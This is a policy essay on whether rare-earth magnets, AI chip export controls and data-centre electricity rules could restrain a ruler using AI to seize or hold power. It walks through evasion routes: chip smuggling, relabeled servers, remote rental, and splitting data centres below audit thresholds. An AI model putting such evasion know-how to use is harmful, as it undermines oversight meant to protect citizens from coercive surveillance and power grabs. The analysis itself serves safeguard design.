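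Magnet plants lag partly because the machinery is hard to get. For example, makers of high-performance magnets spread dysprosium or terbium along the boundaries between the grains, where it is most effective. Only one company outside China sells the equipment for this, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. In December 2023 China also restricted exports of rare-earth technology for nearly every step from leaching clay to coating magnets.

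Money is a smaller problem for governments than for companies. The IEA estimates that meeting demand outside China would take about $60 billion over ten years, less than a tenth of what the four largest American technology companies planned to invest in 2026. But a private refinery has to compete with Chinese plants that are cheaper to build and run. Its investors also have to guess whether China will keep exports limited or flood the market again, which is very difficult when a pause lasts two months at a time.

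Japan has found this dependence hard to escape. After the restrictions of 2010, its government and manufacturers worked together to cut total demand for rare earths by 30%, but fifteen years later its supply was still not secure. In January 2026 China tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan, and Japanese imports of dysprosium fell 82% in the first half of the year, according to a headline in *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

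The workaround time therefore depends on how many magnets a country needs. Replacing Chinese magnets across a whole economy will probably take at least ten years. A government that wanted magnets only for its army or police could give those orders priority at existing plants, and might have enough in a year or two. The 600 tonnes in the robot example are about an eighth of what MP Materials' new plant alone is expected to make each year.

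A stockpile could shorten this to almost nothing. The IEA estimates that storing a year's worth of the exposed imports for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of around $200 million. A stockpile for one ruler would cost far less, and magnets take up little space.

### Motors that need fewer rare earths

Engineers can also reduce the need for Chinese materials by changing the motor, most easily by using less dysprosium and terbium, or none. The April 2025 licence rules do not cover neodymium or praseodymium, so a magnet with no other rare earths needs no licence under those rules. It would lose strength in a very hot motor, but that may not matter in a cheap attack drone that flies once, for a few minutes.

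Motors without rare earths are also common. Many factory machines use induction motors, in which electric currents in the spinning part replace the permanent magnets. Other motors use ferrite magnets, which are made mainly from iron oxide and are much weaker than rare-earth magnets. Both types are generally heavier than rare-earth motors with the same turning force. The extra weight is a serious drawback in a drone or a robot's arm, but a wheeled patrol robot could probably carry it and recharge more often.

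Magnet shortages have hurt carmakers so much partly because they cannot quickly redesign a car that millions of people expect to be safe, efficient and cheap. A ruler desperate to replace the police with machines that could control a city would have much lower standards, so he could accept worse machines made without these magnets.

### A safeguard that one government controls

China's licences put effective pressure on other countries. They stopped factories on another continent and helped bring the United States to a truce. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that control over physical inputs can restrain the powerful, because it shows that some inputs are hard to replace at short notice.

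China's use of this power is less encouraging, because it was ordinary trade bargaining that had nothing to do with whether a buyer was abusing power at home. The government paused and extended the October controls as part of tariff negotiations, and Glaser notes that the latest extension for gallium and other minerals ends at about the same time as the tariff deal. In October 2026 the commerce ministry said it would keep helping European companies get rare-earth licences, and asked Europe to help with licences for Chinese organisations in return.

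The ban on sales to the US military comes closer to a restraint on force. But it restrains a rival state's army whether that army is defending an elected government or overthrowing one. Export licences also don't limit what China's own army and police can buy. If a Chinese leader wanted a loyal force of robots, that leader's government would control the magnets, most of the robot makers and the licences.

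Concentrated control of the magnet supply is arguably still better than none. A single dominant supplier can cause shortages within weeks by refusing to sell, without needing a coalition. If a dozen countries made magnets, a would-be dictator would need only one of them to keep selling. Dividing control of production among countries protects buyers from a supplier who wants to coerce them, but it also makes an embargo against a dangerous buyer much harder to enforce.

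The reply is convincing only if China wants to stop the ruler. China might prefer to supply a friendly dictator, and case-by-case licences let it do so while refusing others. Myanmar is a discouraging precedent, since China put pressure on the groups resisting the military government there. The ruler would also have to need many magnets and have no stockpile. Few plausible cases meet all these conditions.

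Restricting exports may also weaken China's control of the supply. The shortages of 2025 pushed governments to pay for mines and refineries, and the IEA projects that China's share of refining will fall to 70% by 2035 if new projects open on time. But other countries also promised to diversify after 2010, then went back to cheap Chinese supplies.

Reducing dependence on China can concentrate control at home, as the American ban on foreign robots can. The US Department of War has lent MP Materials $150 million and agreed to buy some of its output, which gives the American government influence over one of the few large suppliers outside China.

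A better arrangement might have three or four major suppliers in countries that do not usually act together. No single government could then cut off the world's supply, and a ruler they all opposed would still struggle to find another supplier. The US–China truce already includes a little of this mutual restraint. China's ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States, now paused, was widely seen as retaliation for American controls on chip technology, where the United States and its allies are stronger.

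## AI chips and the factories that make them

The chips that run a downloaded model must hold its weights in memory and carry out billions of calculations for every word it writes. A ruler who wants a single copy as an adviser may need only one server, but using many copies to read a country's messages or replace its civil servants takes far more chips. A chip shortage could therefore still limit what a would-be ruler does with a free model.

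The United States and its allies dominate the supply of AI chips, as China dominates the supply of magnets. The American government has withheld these chips from China since 2022, in one of the best-documented tests of restricting a physical input.

### From design to finished chip

Making an AI chip takes five main steps:

1. **Design.** Engineers lay out the circuits and write the software that lets programmers use them. Most design companies own no factories.
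2. **Lithography machines.** These print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which they produce by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second.
3. **Fabrication.** A factory prints, etches and coats each wafer dozens of times over several months. A new leading-edge factory costs roughly $20 billion and takes years to build.
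4. **High-bandwidth memory.** Memory makers stack chips on top of each other to feed data to the processor quickly. This matters a great deal for running models, because the processor has to read the weights from memory again and again as it writes.
5. **Packaging.** Another factory joins the processor and the memory on a shared base with thousands of tiny connections.

Very few companies can do each step at the highest level. The shares below are rough figures for 2025:

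| Step | Leading companies | Share | Closest Chinese substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD (United States) | Nvidia has more than half of AI compute | Huawei's Ascend chips |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | A prototype |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% | SMIC, several years behind |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly 100% together, with SK Hynix above half | CXMT, at least a generation behind |
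| Packaging for AI chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | Most of the market | Several firms with less advanced methods |

No country can do all five steps at this level alone, but the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could each cause a severe shortage by refusing to take part. The United States has the most influence, because almost every step uses American technology, and American export rules cover many foreign products that depend on that technology.

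China has partly worked around its lack of EUV machines, which the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell there. Its largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, uses older machines with a longer wavelength and prints the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. Every extra pass raises the cost and the chance of a fault. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for one.

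China still made few AI chips in 2025. That June, Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. Even if each had matched an Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, their combined compute would have equalled about 1.5% of what chipmakers sold worldwide in 2025. Huawei's output has probably grown since. The American government has also tried to limit the market for these chips abroad. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risked breaking American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*.

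### Who owns the chips and who uses them

A chip manufacturer can refuse to sell more chips, but the owner of a data centre decides who uses the chips already running. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI measures compute in H100 equivalents, based on each chip's top speed, which is only a rough guide to how useful the chip is. Its data also miss some owners.

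The companies that develop the leading models are often tenants. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used, in H100-equivalents | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
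| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold around 20 million by then, but not all were running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 12 to 16 million were running and concludes that the five developers probably used less than half of that capacity. The rest runs smaller companies' models, open-weight models, and the systems that choose advertisements and videos.

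That share may grow quickly. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute and kept growing theirs a third faster than everyone else, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five, according to an illustration by Epoch AI. Epoch AI does not treat this as a forecast because two years of data are too few for a reliable trend.

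Concentrated ownership of AI chips matters even when model weights are open, because exclusive access to compute is still an advantage. If everyone had the same model, an executive who could secretly divert a tenth of OpenAI's compute would still have the equivalent of 174,000 H100s, far more than most governments. There is some protection when the chips' owner and user are different companies, because an owner such as Microsoft or Amazon might notice what a tenant was doing and cut it off. No owner has a majority of the world's AI compute either, and Google, the largest, has about a quarter. But the five largest owners are all subject to the US government, so these protections would be much weaker against an American president than against an executive.

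### How restricted chips reached Chinese customers

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies still had three ways to get compute: buying smuggled chips, renting chips in another country, or designing their own and having a foreign factory make them.

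The largest smuggling allegation concerns around 240,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* recounts an investigation in which The Information, a technology news site, linked the trade to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Accounts of an investigation in Indonesia also conflict. The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026) cites a report that police searched the company's Jakarta office and found server racks without AI chips, but the police say they had not searched anything.

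In October 2026 American prosecutors charged the owner of a computer supplier with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China. They allege that he bought the servers using false documents about who would use them, then shipped them through Malaysia and Singapore. In another case, smugglers allegedly used hairdryers to loosen the serial-number labels on real servers and moved the labels to dummy machines, so that inspectors would think the servers had never left (Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026)).

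Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026 and another 30 in October. They suspect the same group in both cases and link it to seizures worth more than $25 million in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. That total is about 0.3% of the value in the Megaspeed allegation. Either the allegation is greatly exaggerated or customs officers catch only a small part of the trade.

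Renting chips abroad was simpler than smuggling them and, for a long time, apparently legal. The chips stay in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore, and the customer in China uploads a model and receives the results over the internet. In January 2025 the analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of several American cloud companies, including Oracle and Google. He also said that much of Malaysia's new data-centre capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

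Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that runs export controls, said that sales to such subsidiaries had required a licence since 2023. Quartz (2026) reports that the guidance followed questions about whether Chinese firms had obtained high-end chips in countries such as Malaysia. BIS (2026) said that genuine data-centre operators could keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

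American policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, which is as fast as the H100 but has more memory. BIS considers each application separately and limits sales of a chip to China to half the volume that American customers buy. It is therefore hard to say what a complete cut-off would have done. A Chinese company had the world's best open model in December 2026 despite the restrictions that did apply.

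### The American rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule that covers all three routes, and it took effect three days later. Under its central provision, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if they know that it gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). These are companies with headquarters in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran and Myanmar.

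TPP measures a chip's top speed. The formula counts how many trillion operations the chip can do per second, then multiplies this by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Without the second step, a chip could appear faster just by using shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

At 8 bits the H100 does twice as many operations, so the result is the same. Dividing the threshold of 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 H100s exceed it. National Law Review calculates that fewer of Nvidia's newer chips would be enough, either 334 B200s or 223 B300s.

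The rule adds up the compute at linked data centres, including sites linked only by software, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting chips between buildings. It also covers access through intermediaries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a customer in an unrestricted country that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Data centres do not need a licence for chips used only to recommend products or content, which may exempt much of what online shops and social media companies do.

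Chip sellers must now collect evidence of how a foreign data centre screens the customers who rent its chips, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a restricted use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator may need a licence if it later starts using these chips to serve restricted customers. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get one.

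A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Shipments to about 40 countries already needed licences (The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). BIS will decide case by case, partly on how well each country enforces its own export controls (Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the shipments are reported monthly (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

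The rule aims to close the third route by making it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for designers that BIS has not approved. BIS had reason to worry, because TSMC had unknowingly made large numbers of processors for Huawei through another company. The restriction also affects friendly countries. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in Israel that lack approval.

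The rule also drops an American control on exporting some closed models' weights, which the previous administration announced in January 2025 as part of a broader set of rules that BIS never enforced. American export controls have shifted from model weights to the hardware that runs the models.

BIS may have trouble defending the rule in court. It previously advised that export controls did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider does not ship anything to the user. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS now claims that a rule from 2023 already restricted data centres that mainly serve Chinese companies.

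The rule has a large gap within the United States, because it does not stop a Chinese company from renting a chip in an American data centre if the chip never leaves the country. Abroad, the exemption for American companies gives them an advantage over local competitors. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that firms renting from an American cloud provider would be less affected than those that wanted their own chips. If more customers rent from American providers, the 71% share of compute owned by five American companies will probably rise further.

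By early December 2026, shipments to Singapore were stalling while companies worked out what they had to prove. The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls* cites unconfirmed reports that Nvidia and other suppliers had paused or reduced deliveries. It is too early to tell whether Chinese companies have lost much capacity.

The rule's main weakness as a safeguard against power seizure is that it applies according to where a company is headquartered, regardless of what the company does with the chips. It could hinder the military government of Myanmar, but it does not apply to someone planning a coup in France or the United States. The rule may also be negotiable. It came out in the week President Trump travelled to China to meet Xi Jinping, and an analyst told CNA that it could serve as a "fresh bargaining chip".

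### What 758 chips can do

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 2,300 times as much compute as the threshold, but 758 H100s can still run many copies of an open model.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, published figures for a day of its own service in early 2025. It used an average of about 227 servers, each with eight H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same processing speed but slower connections between chips. The estimate takes four steps:

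1. The servers wrote 168 billion tokens in 24 hours, or about 1.94 million per second. A token is a word or part of a word.
2. Each server therefore wrote about 8,600 tokens per second.
3. A cluster of 758 H100s fills about 95 such servers, so it could write roughly 800,000 tokens per second.
4. Each user received about 20 tokens per second, so the cluster could serve around 40,000 users at once.

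In this sense, the cluster runs 40,000 copies of the model, each writing much faster than a person can type. The number depends heavily on the task. DeepSeek's users averaged about 5,000 tokens per conversation, but a model that works alone for hours may need to keep 100,000 or more in memory, which could plausibly cut the number of copies to 4,000. Some current open models are also larger than DeepSeek's was, although the software that runs them has improved.

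The same figures show how many chips a ruler might need to replace people in the country of 50 million from the policing estimate:

| Who the copies replace | Copies | H100s for short tasks | H100s for long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officers, with one copy for each robot | 150,000 | 2,800 | 28,000 |
| Government officials | 500,000 | 9,500 | 95,000 |
| Office workers | 10 million | 190,000 | 1.9 million |

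These are estimates of scale, and they assume the model can do the job at all. Controlling a robot from live video would take more compute than writing text, and some of that compute would have to be inside the robot. But copies of the model can work all night, as robots can, which would lower the estimates.

Surveillance takes much less computing power, because a model reads faster than it writes. By DeepSeek's figures, 95 servers could read about 260 billion tokens of new text a day. If each of the 50 million people wrote 3,000 tokens a day (a little over 2,000 words), the total would be 150 billion. A cluster of about the threshold size could read everything they wrote, including messages between soldiers thinking of refusing orders. At the price implied by the Megaspeed allegation, about $31,000 per chip, the cluster would cost around $24 million and fit in an ordinary building.

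Chip controls therefore offer almost no protection against a coup. Plotters who needed AI could rent 758 H100s for about $255,000 a week, at $2 an hour per chip, and small attack drones run on cheap processors that are far too slow for the export rules to cover. Chips would limit a ruler who wants to run a whole economy without its workers more seriously, since that could take as much compute as OpenAI used in 2025.

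### How falling compute needs weaken the controls

The number of chips needed for a given task is falling. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months. At that rate, training to the same standard would take an eighth of the compute after two years. Running a model has also become cheaper, because small models have caught up with older frontier models and a dollar buys about 30% more compute each year.

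If the compute needed to do an office worker's job halved every year, the number of H100s in the table would fall from 190,000 to about 24,000 in three years. The limit of 12 million TPP would also become looser in effect, because the same 758 chips could do eight times as much work. BIS could lower the limit, but it would then have to check many more customers, including universities and small companies.

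So far, better efficiency has not made compute less valuable. Epoch AI notes that the price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026, despite new chips and better models. Developers use the savings to run models for longer and give them harder tasks. A country with ten times the compute of its rival still has an advantage if both become more efficient at the same rate.

The value of chip controls therefore depends on whether the ruler is up against a rival state or ordinary citizens. If a rival state has similar models, the amount of compute on each side matters, so a shortage of chips could be a lasting handicap. Ordinary citizens are not competing with the ruler to run more copies of a model, so once a few hundred chips are enough to watch a country, a ruler with a thousandth as many chips as an American company can watch it just as effectively.

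### Chips already sold

The 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 will keep working whatever governments do about new sales, unless somebody can switch them off remotely. They are spread across thousands of buildings, and some are in countries that would not cooperate with an embargo. If 240,000 chips did reach China, they would be enough for more than 300 clusters at the American threshold size.

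AI chips wear out slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips and memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. If every interruption had permanently disabled a chip, about 9% of the chips would have failed in a year at that rate, and more than 60% would still have been working after five years. The true failure rate was probably lower, because a restart or repair can often fix the problem.

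A ruler cut off from new chips would have a shrinking share of the world's stock. If that stock tripled every year, as it did in 2025, his share would fall to a ninth of its original size in two years. But the chips he already had would become more useful as other people released better open models, which he could download from abroad. An embargo on hardware alone would therefore not stop his AI from improving.

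Getting around chip controls can therefore take anywhere from days to more than a decade. A plotter who needs a small cluster can rent one almost immediately. A state that needs hundreds of thousands of chips can smuggle some and rent others, but that takes months or years and becomes riskier as the amounts grow. To make comparable chips at home, it would have to build every step of the supply chain. China has gone without EUV machines since at least 2019 and still could not replace them in 2025, despite huge subsidies and a large electronics industry.

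Few other countries could even try, so most rulers would have to buy their chips in advance. At $31,000 each, 190,000 H100s would cost about $6 billion. An elected government could buy that many over several years for its hospitals, tax offices and universities, and suppliers would have little reason to refuse. If its leader later seized power, the chips would already be in the country.

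## Electricity for data centres

A ruler can buy AI chips years in advance, but the chips need electricity for as long as they run, and nobody can stockpile years' worth of it. A large data centre is also hard to hide, and it usually needs permission from several bodies before it can draw power. Cutting the power therefore looks like a way to restrain someone who already has the chips and a downloaded model.

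Controlling the electricity supply to data centres would do little against a coup, since plotters can rent chips that already have power. Electricity matters more to a ruler who wants AI to run a country's offices and security forces for years.

### How power reaches the chips

Most large data centres take power from the transmission grid, the high-voltage lines that carry electricity over long distances. A grid line ends at a substation beside the site, where transformers lower the voltage and circuit breakers can disconnect the supply. Smaller transformers lower the voltage again before the power reaches the servers. Batteries cover interruptions of a few minutes, and diesel generators usually take over if the grid stays down. Some sites also have their own power plant, often gas-fired.

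Several parties can refuse this supply or cut it off:

- **Local governments and environmental agencies** can refuse permits for the building or its generators.
- **The grid operator**, which balances supply and demand across a region, can delay a connection while it studies whether the lines can carry the load. In an emergency, it can order utilities to cut customers off.
- **The utility** owns the local lines and often the substation. Its staff can disconnect a site by opening a breaker.
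- **The regulator** sets the rules for the utility and, in some places, for the grid operator.
- **Equipment makers** can refuse to sell a transformer or a turbine. After a sale they have less influence, mainly through repairs and spare parts.
- **The gas supplier** can shut the pipeline to an on-site power plant.

Power station workers can also refuse to do their jobs. In May 1974, strikers in Northern Ireland who opposed a government shared between Protestant and Catholic parties cut electricity output so far that much of the economy stopped. The government collapsed after two weeks. Withholding electricity can therefore help bring down a government, including an elected one.

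### Gas turbines and transformers

Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines: GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan. Estimates of their combined share range from about two-thirds to nine-tenths. Buyers who ordered a large turbine in 2025 typically faced a wait of four to seven years. The makers are expanding, but few foundries can cast blades that withstand the heat inside a turbine.

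Companies that make large transformers include Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and several in South Korea and China. They build most of these transformers to order, and the International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that delivery could take up to four years. The United States imports most of its large transformers and has only one domestic producer of the special steel in their cores.

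These queues slow down every buyer, but refusing a particular buyer is harder. In 2017, Siemens found that turbines it had sold for a power station in southern Russia had been moved to Crimea, in breach of European sanctions. The turbines later supplied power there. A cluster of a few hundred chips avoids these obstacles because it needs only a standard transformer, like those that serve office blocks.

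### How Texas can cut off large users

Texas has unusually detailed rules on who can cut off a data centre's power. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the state's main grid, and the Public Utility Commission regulates it. During a winter storm in February 2021, power plants could not meet demand, so ERCOT ordered blackouts that affected millions of homes. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025 (Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*), makes large new electricity users share such cuts.

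Most of its connection rules apply to sites that would use more than 75 megawatts (MW), about as much as 60,000 American homes. Developers must show that they control the land, pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state. The law then provides for cuts in three situations:

1. **Blackouts.** Utilities must be able to cut off customers on the transmission grid when ERCOT orders blackouts, and must install any equipment this needs before connecting them. The requirement covers only customers connected after 31 December 2025, with exceptions for critical industrial and gas facilities.
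2. **Shortages before blackouts.** If a large site has backup generators that can meet at least half its demand, ERCOT can have the utility order it to run them or use less power. ERCOT must first use nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market.
3. **Sharing a power plant.** A large data centre that wants to take power directly from an existing plant generally needs the commission's approval. The commission can require the data centre to reduce its use in an emergency.

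A case in July 2026 tested the third power. A developer wanted to build a second data centre beside a wind farm, raising the two centres' combined demand to about twice what the wind farm could produce. The commission approved the 260 MW project on condition that it could shut down completely within 30 minutes, by physical breaker if necessary, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. An industry analyst said that such projects would now essentially need full backup power. If he is right, the rule will lead data centres to install generators that could also keep them running when someone cuts off their electricity for another reason.

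The commission also voted in July for rules under which data centres may have to disconnect if they drop off the grid during brief disturbances (E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). These rules and the powers in Senate Bill 6 protect the grid, but none of them lets ERCOT cut off a data centre because someone is using its chips to plan a coup or read citizens' messages.

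### The governor's pause of August 2026

By August 2026, large users had asked to connect 474 gigawatts to the Texas grid, more than five times its record demand. About 90% of this was for data centres. Many of the projects will never be built, partly because developers apply in several places at once. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

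On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott told the commission and ERCOT to audit every data centre seeking a connection before any more could move forward. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) lists what developers had to disclose, including tax breaks, electricity and water use, effects on neighbours, and who owned or controlled each project. It does not include what the computers would do or who would rent them.

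ERCOT postponed its study of the first group of large projects. It also planned to ask about projects between 25 and 75 MW, which had requested about 8.8 GW in total, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). But the pause did not shut down any data centre already running. It may also not have applied to projects that relied entirely on their own generators, or to those in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026).

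Abbott closed part of this gap on 21 September, when he ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres until the audit was complete. On-site gas plants need air permits, so the order could affect projects that never applied to ERCOT. Within days, the agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas power projects meant for data centres, according to a report by two campaign groups. Abbott's press secretary said the agency had not approved any permits. In the same month, the commission softened its planned connection rules by dropping a non-refundable fee and extending deadlines (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

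Construction also continued during the pause. The software company Oracle said in September that six of the eight buildings at a campus in Abilene were ready. Epoch AI puts the capacity of those six at 618 MW. It estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, according to Kern (2026) in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*.

Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an immediate moratorium on data centres. The environmental agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, before Abbott left office. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that the agency believed the audit was complete. ERCOT had finished only one part of the audit, gathering information about effects on communities, and its reports were still due on 10 December.

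By 3 December, 95% of the projects had answered ERCOT's questions. But only six of more than 400 had said they were open to publishing their answers, and the state will not list those that refuse (KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026)). The audit has therefore given officials detailed information about planned data centres, but the public may see very little of it.

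### Whether anyone could stop the governor

One elected official started the pause with a letter, and the agencies began carrying it out within days. The governor appoints the utility commissioners with the state senate's approval. The legislature was not due to meet until January 2027, and only the governor can call it into special session. ERCOT had to ask the commission, which had received the same letter, for permission to miss its own deadlines.

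Developers could have gone to court, but a lawsuit can easily take longer than the pause lasted. Voters removed Abbott but replaced him with someone who wants a stronger pause. Abbott's early critics thought he was doing too little. *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (Webb, 2026) quotes Hinojosa saying that Abbott had "taken millions from data center CEOs" and that his pause might last a single day.

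An official with this much discretion can also favour friends. A governor could, for example, pause every project and then approve the permits of supporters. The first permit after the freeze appears to have gone to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase. That does not show that SpaceX received special treatment, since some company had to be first.

Control is more divided across the United States as a whole. PJM, the grid operator for a region stretching from Chicago to the East Coast, wanted large new users to secure extra power or be the first to lose supply in an emergency. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected that part of the plan because it thought the states should decide which users to cut off first, but it let PJM start a register of large users in October 2026 (FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago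 electricity customers*).

This division might help against a president who tried to seize power, because a hostile governor could refuse new connections for the president's data centres. But the federal energy secretary can order power plants to run and deliver electricity in an emergency, which might let a president override a state. Where one government appoints the grid operator, the regulator and the head of the utility, a ruler would already control all three.

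### The case for energy-based safeguards

Supporters of using electricity to make AI safer argue that governments have a chance to notice a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts before it opens, because it needs land, substations, transformers and permits. Before allowing a grid connection, governments could require information about the site's owners, main customers and kind of AI work. Inspectors could check the answers, and the authorities could agree in advance when they may cut the power.

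Some electricity suppliers already treat one kind of computing differently from everything else they supply, for energy reasons. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has a separate tariff for cryptocurrency miners that use at least 50 kilowatts. With two hours' notice, it can reduce their supply to 5% of their recent peak, for up to 300 hours a year. In January 2022, Kazakhstan's state grid company cut off cryptocurrency miners during a power shortage.

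Supporters see control of electricity as an extra layer of protection that fails in different ways from the others, though not as enough on its own. Smuggled chips still need power, for example, and a manual breaker works even if someone has taken over a data centre's software. Supporters concede that energy is less concentrated than chips, since many countries and companies can generate power and a data centre can generate its own. They also accept that officials could abuse the information for surveillance or political favours, which is a serious concern when those officials are themselves trying to hold on to power.

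### How much AI use the grid can reveal

The size of AI use that electricity can reveal depends on how much power each chip needs. In March 2025, Colossus, a data centre that Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, used about 300 MW for 200,000 chips:

300,000 kW ÷ 200,000 chips = 1.5 kW per chip

At that rate, 750 chips, roughly the number at which the American export rule applies, need about 1.1 MW. Many ordinary businesses draw that much, including hospitals, cold stores and small factories. A utility would see a large customer with steady demand day and night but would have little reason to suspect AI.

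The thresholds for large users are much higher. Texas's threshold of 75 MW is enough to power 50,000 such chips, about 66 times as many as the export rule allows. Even 25 MW, the floor for the audit's questions, would power nearly 17,000. Pennsylvania's model rules start at 50 MW, or about 33,000 chips, and count a site's full demand even if it generates some of its own power (K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers* (2026)).

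The same rate of 1.5 kW gives the power needed for each use of AI in the hypothetical country of 50 million people:

| What the AI does | H100s needed | Power | Would it exceed the Texas thresholds at one site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everyone's written messages | 758 | 1.1 MW | No |
| Controls 150,000 police robots | 2,800–28,000 | 4–42 MW | At the upper end, the 25 MW floor |
| Replaces 500,000 officials | 9,500–95,000 | 14–143 MW | At the upper end, both |
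| Replaces 10 million office workers | 190,000–1.9 million | 285–2,850 MW | Yes, both |

Existing rules for large users would therefore probably reveal an attempt to replace a country's office workers, but not an attempt to read their messages. They might miss even the larger project if the ruler split it across several sites. Senate Bill 6 counts the demand at a single site, so twelve data centres of just under 25 MW each could together use the 285 MW without any reaching the audit threshold. The American chip rule is stricter in this respect because it counts linked sites together.

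Governments could lower the thresholds. The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use every year, which would cover a cluster of 750 chips. Québec's tariff starts at the equivalent of about 33 chips. But the European reports don't cover what the computers do, and both systems depend largely on customers being honest about what they have installed, so someone who hid a cluster in a factory could declare only the factory.

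Better chips also make small clusters harder to notice. A cluster of 223 Nvidia B300s exceeds the export threshold. Each B300 uses up to twice as much power as an H100, but the whole cluster would need only about 0.7 MW if cooling and other equipment added the same proportion as at Colossus.

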